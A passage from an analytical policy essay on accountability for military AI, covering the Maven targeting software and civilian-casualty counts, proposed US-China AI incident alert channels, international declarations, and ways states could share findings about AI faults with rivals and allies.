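The title of Shabibi's version for The Intercept, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), is therefore accurate about the order of events, but that order does not show that AI caused the rise. His narrower conclusion is better supported. He finds no evidence in the data that Maven reduced civilian harm, as its advocates had claimed it would. But the data do not disprove that claim either, because under the looser rules even more civilians might have died without the software.

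To measure Maven's effect, researchers would need to know which strikes it contributed to. They could then compare strikes with and without it in the same months and under the same rules. This comparison could still mislead if commanders had used Maven mainly for the most difficult targets, so researchers would also need the planning files.

### What outsiders can establish by themselves

The Airwars counts are still valuable because the official counts have been far lower. The Intercept (2020) reported that by February 2020, US Africa Command had admitted only two civilian deaths in more than a decade of attacks in Somalia. Airwars counted at least 104 in the four years of its Maven comparison alone. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command stopped publishing casualty estimates and civilian-harm assessments in 2025.

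Outsiders can often establish who died and who attacked them. The Guardian (2026) used photographs, video and X-rays to investigate a US airstrike on the Somali town of Jamaame and found that it had killed at least 12 civilians, eight of them children. But photographs and X-rays cannot show how the attackers chose the target. The United States had not admitted any civilian deaths in Jamaame, and six months later no official investigation appeared to have begun.

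That information usually has to come from insiders. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, US helicopters fired on a vehicle carrying three farm workers. Two died and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. The public learned only in 2026, from Manson's book, that Maven had detected the vehicle after human observers missed it. The US military had rejected Barakat's claim, and it never released the results of a second review. The software was right that there was a vehicle, but it is still unclear what the commander knew about the people inside.

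Sometimes the military may not know whether AI was used in a strike. On 2 February 2024, a US airstrike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. Central Command's chief technology officer said that month that Maven had helped to identify the more than 85 targets attacked that night. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi and sent his family a letter of condolence. When Airwars and The Independent asked about AI, a spokesperson first said there was "no indication" that anyone had used it in the targeting process, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the technology officer had described.

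If that second answer is true, the military cannot warn other units about a Maven error that contributed to al-Rawi's death, or check whether a later version corrected it. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency already puts a standard notice on intelligence products created with the help of AI. A simple remedy may be for commands to copy that notice and the software version into the record of every strike that relies on such a product.

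## Sharing findings between states

A military that cannot determine whether AI contributed to its own strike cannot inform other governments. They often need to know, because a drone may stray across a border, an ally may use the same faulty model, or a rival may have only minutes to decide whether it is under attack. A government can quickly notify a rival that an event was unintended, explain the cause later, or share technical lessons with allies who use the same system.

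### Notice, explanation and technical lessons

| What a state shares | When | Evidence it needs | What it gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice to a rival | Minutes to hours | The orders and approvals in force, the system's position, and the steps under way to stop it | That the state lost control of a system |
| Explanation to a rival | Weeks to months | A timeline, the software version and a replay | The type of weakness, and often how the military chooses targets |
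| Technical lessons for allies | A warning within days, details later | The conditions that trigger the fault, the affected versions and the retest results | Exactly how to cause the failure |

A state can notify a rival of an accident before it knows the cause. Officials only have to establish that nobody ordered the event, which they can do from orders and approval records before any engineer has examined the model. *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (Baptista and Chen, 2026) reports that Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai has proposed a military hotline for this purpose. A government could use it to describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" will often be the safest description, because early accounts can be wrong, as the first US account of Flight 655 was, and a rival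 that catches a false statement has less reason to believe later ones.

India's accidental launch of a missile into Pakistan in 2022 is an example of late notice, though it is not known to have involved AI. The unarmed missile landed near Mian Channu on 9 March. India acknowledged the launch two days later, after Pakistan had made it public, and blamed a technical malfunction during maintenance. Pakistan asked for a joint investigation, but India held its own. In August India dismissed three air force officers, now attributing the launch to their departure from standard procedures instead of a malfunction. Pakistan rejected the inquiry as inadequate, but it had not retaliated for the launch, which killed nobody.

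### The US-China channel

On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed that Washington and Beijing notify each other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he presented this as a communication channel, not a treaty. After President Xi Jinping visited Washington that week, both governments announced that they would set up the channel. The Chinese list of results, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), mentions the channel in one sentence.

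The published terms of the U.S.-China alert channel give few details. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Seven weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert.

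The announcements neither include nor exclude military systems, but the negotiators seem to have had mainly other systems in mind. Treasury and trade officials handled the talks, and Bessent spoke of serious incidents involving each country's "super intelligence" models, the White House's term for advanced AI. A small vision model in a drone might not qualify. The two militaries separately agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication, which ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) covered as a distinct result of the summit. If a Chinese drone fired on a US ship because of a software fault, officials could use either channel, or each office could assume that the other was handling it. The second outcome is a real danger in Washington, where several agencies share responsibility for AI and national security. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms-control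 department.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the same interview he spoke more narrowly of "major" military operations, which could leave out a single drone strike. Neither side has explained how the agreement will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A rival would need approval records to check a claim that a human was involved, and neither government has publicly offered to show any.

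Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that it is more useful to judge the channel as a confidence-building measure than as arms control. Such measures are voluntary and aim to make rivals more transparent to each other, so the lack of verification is not a defect in itself. The lack of a shared threshold for sending notices is more serious, because if one side expects a notice after every malfunction and the other sends one only after deaths, they will interpret silence differently.

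A channel also fails if nobody answers, as when Chinese officials refused US calls about the suspected spy balloon in February 2023. The political scientist Carla Freeman, quoted by Baptista and Chen, expects Chinese officials to wait until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. A telephone line is therefore a poor model for AI incidents, and the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which Washington and Moscow set up under a 1987 agreement, are a better one. They exchange short formatted messages around the clock, so staff can receive and read a notice even if no one there has the authority to reply.

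Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, points out a limit to that model. The nuclear centres pass on information about what governments do, but companies hold much of the information about AI failures. Some recent hacking incidents came to light only because companies reported them. The objection is strongest when a laboratory's AI system breaks into a foreign network. It is weaker for a weapon in service, because the military at least knows where the weapon was and who launched it.

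### The Chinese cargo ship

The channel might be used for incidents like a near miss in the spring of 2026. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, retells a CNN story based on four sources. During the war with Iran, an intelligence analyst at US Special Operations Command used an AI chatbot to process information about a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East. The chatbot produced a report that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces had assembled to board the ship when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

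Huxiu suggests that the incident led to the channel, noting that CNN published its story two days before Bessent made his proposal. Neither government has confirmed a link, and the timing is weak evidence because officials normally prepare such talks well in advance.

The United States probably would not have reported this incident through the channel, because nobody had boarded the ship and a notice would have revealed both the plan and the surveillance behind it. If the boarding had gone ahead, China would have learned of it from the crew, but would not have known that it was based on something a chatbot had made up. The United States could then have used a notice to explain that the boarding was a mistake and not a new policy of searching Chinese ships. According to Huxiu, the two governments still disagree about who decides what counts as a serious threat to national security. A simpler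 rule would avoid that dispute by requiring a notice whenever an AI error contributes to the use of force against the other side's people, ships or aircraft.

### What the wider international texts require

The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, comes closest to a rule on records. States that endorse it should build military AI with methods, data sources and documentation that their own defence personnel can audit. They should also be able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, China and Russia have not endorsed it, and it does not require states to investigate an accident or share the findings.

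The third REAIM summit on responsible military AI took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. About 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed its principles, which affirm human responsibility and encourage states to share information on their oversight arrangements where national security allows. The United States and China did not sign. Information about oversight would help outsiders judge an inquiry, but it would not include the inquiry's findings.

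UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed eleven guiding principles, including that accountability cannot be transferred to machines. The principles call for a responsible human chain of command but do not list the records that would show whether one existed. Negotiators have since worked on a fuller text.

Britain wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The compact would rest on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI, which the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) announced on 30 November. It would also call for incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The G20 includes the United States, China and Russia, which makes it more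 important for sharing findings than a group of like-minded states. But the compact is still a proposal, and governments could easily reach agreement by exempting their armed forces, as the EU did in its AI Act.

### The Incidents at Sea agreement

In the 1960s US and Soviet warships often followed each other closely, and some collided. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days in the Sea of Japan. Five years later the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea agreement. It required ships to keep clear of each other and forbade crews to simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at passing ships. The two navies also had to exchange information about collisions and other incidents through their naval attachés, and to meet every year to review how the agreement was working.

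Some of this would carry over to AI quite well. The participants were naval officers who understood the equipment and could discuss an incident without turning it into a diplomatic dispute. The annual meeting gave them a reason to keep records and a fixed deadline for explaining their actions. Engineers and officers from both sides could review AI incidents in the same way, including minor ones that would never justify an urgent call.

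AI accidents differ from collisions at sea in how much both sides can see. When Soviet ships bumped two American warships in the Black Sea in 1988, both crews could see who had hit whom, and the governments argued about whether the Americans had a right to be there. After an AI accident, the rival state sees only that a drone turned and fired. The evidence of the fault is in software and logs that only the drone's owner holds, so the two states may not even agree on what happened.

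But the agreement banned conduct that the other navy could see, so neither side had to know why a captain had behaved dangerously. A similar agreement could require uncrewed vessels and drones to stay a set distance from the other side's ships, and to show by an agreed signal when they are operating without a human in control. Radar could confirm the distance, but not whether the signal was true. A drone that came too close would break the rule whether the cause was an order, a bad model or a jammed receiver. Such rules could prevent some accidents at sea and in the air, but not a strike on a building that a decision-support system has misidentified, because the other side would have no conduct to observe before the strike.

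### Calling an attack an accident

The main objection to any such channel is that a state can attack deliberately and then call it an accident. A rival who knows this may ignore the notice. The effect can be put in numbers:

`odds of accident after = odds before × P(evidence if accident) / P(evidence if attack)`

A state can easily send a notice after either an accident or a deliberate attack, so the notice is weak evidence of an accident. Suppose a rival considers the two equally likely. If states would send a notice after 95 per cent of accidents and 80 per cent of deliberate attacks (both figures are invented), receiving one raises the rival's estimate of the probability of an accident only from 50 to 54 per cent.

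Actions that would spoil a real attack are better evidence of an accident. Suppose the notice adds that every other drone in the area will turn back by 14:20, and the rival's radar confirms that they do. If a state would do this after 90 per cent of accidents but only 20 per cent of attacks, the probability of an accident rises to 84 per cent. This is the most useful evidence a government can offer in the first minutes, since no log could be checked in that time. It is weaker evidence if the first strike has already achieved everything an attacker wanted.

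Tamper-evident logs can support a state's later explanation to a rival if someone the rival trusts holds the codes from the logs' hash chains. But the logs might not show that a commander gave the order by telephone or that engineers planted the fault on purpose. Depositing codes for each model version would help with planted faults, because an error already present in a version deposited a year earlier is less suspicious than one introduced in an update the night before the incident.

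The rival can also check its own records. If the drone's log shows that it lost its satellite signal at 14:02, and the rival switched on a jammer at that moment, an accident becomes a more plausible explanation. The rival may not want to admit this, because that would reveal the jammer.

A trusted third party could examine the evidence and replay the event without passing on secrets. It would report only whether the version matched, whether the error recurred and whether the log contained an approval. This would require access to the evidence and the consent of the states involved. Investigators lacked access in one earlier case and consent in another. After a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 in 1983, ICAO investigated without the flight recorders, which the Soviet Union had secretly recovered. Russia handed them over about a decade later, and ICAO had to reopen its inquiry.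 After the Kunduz attack in 2015, the International Humanitarian Fact-Finding Commission, a permanent body created under Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, offered to investigate. It needed the consent of the United States and Afghanistan and never received it.

States would therefore have to agree before an accident on the third party and what it may see. Even then, the third party could rule out some lies but could not prove that no one intended the harm. This would mostly benefit a state that is telling the truth and wants to be believed. It would also make refusal more informative, because a government would have to explain why it was withdrawing access it had promised.

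### Lessons for allies

Allies have less reason to suspect each other of lying, but they need more detail. Within two weeks of a US F-35 crash in South Carolina in September 2018, the American services and foreign operators of the jet suspended flights to inspect a fuel tube in the engine. Crews replaced suspect tubes and returned the other aircraft to service. To do this, they needed only the name of the part and a way to recognise a bad one, not the full accident report.

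Equipment with a faulty AI model may be easier to find than equipment with a faulty part, because a version number identifies every identical copy of the model, but it is harder to repair because there is no working part to swap in. An ally that has retrained the model on its own images may also have removed the fault or made it worse. Allies therefore need to know what conditions trigger the fault, as well as the version number, so that they can test their own copies.

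Because an enemy could exploit those conditions, the state could send the information in stages. On the first day, it could warn every user not to use the affected version against people, without giving the cause. It could later send the test scenes to users that can protect the details. The vendor could issue the warning instead, as aircraft manufacturers do with safety bulletins, if its contract allowed it to warn foreign customers. US rules currently restrict such warnings by engineers who learn of a fault from a privileged report.

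NATO has standardisation agreements on exchanging safety information about aircraft and missiles and on investigating accidents involving them or drones, but decision-support systems fall into none of these categories. NATO uses a version of Maven, so if the Minab inquiry finds that the screen hid the age of the data, officers in other NATO countries may be approving targets from the same kind of screen. The Pentagon could tell them which display setting to change without naming any intelligence source.
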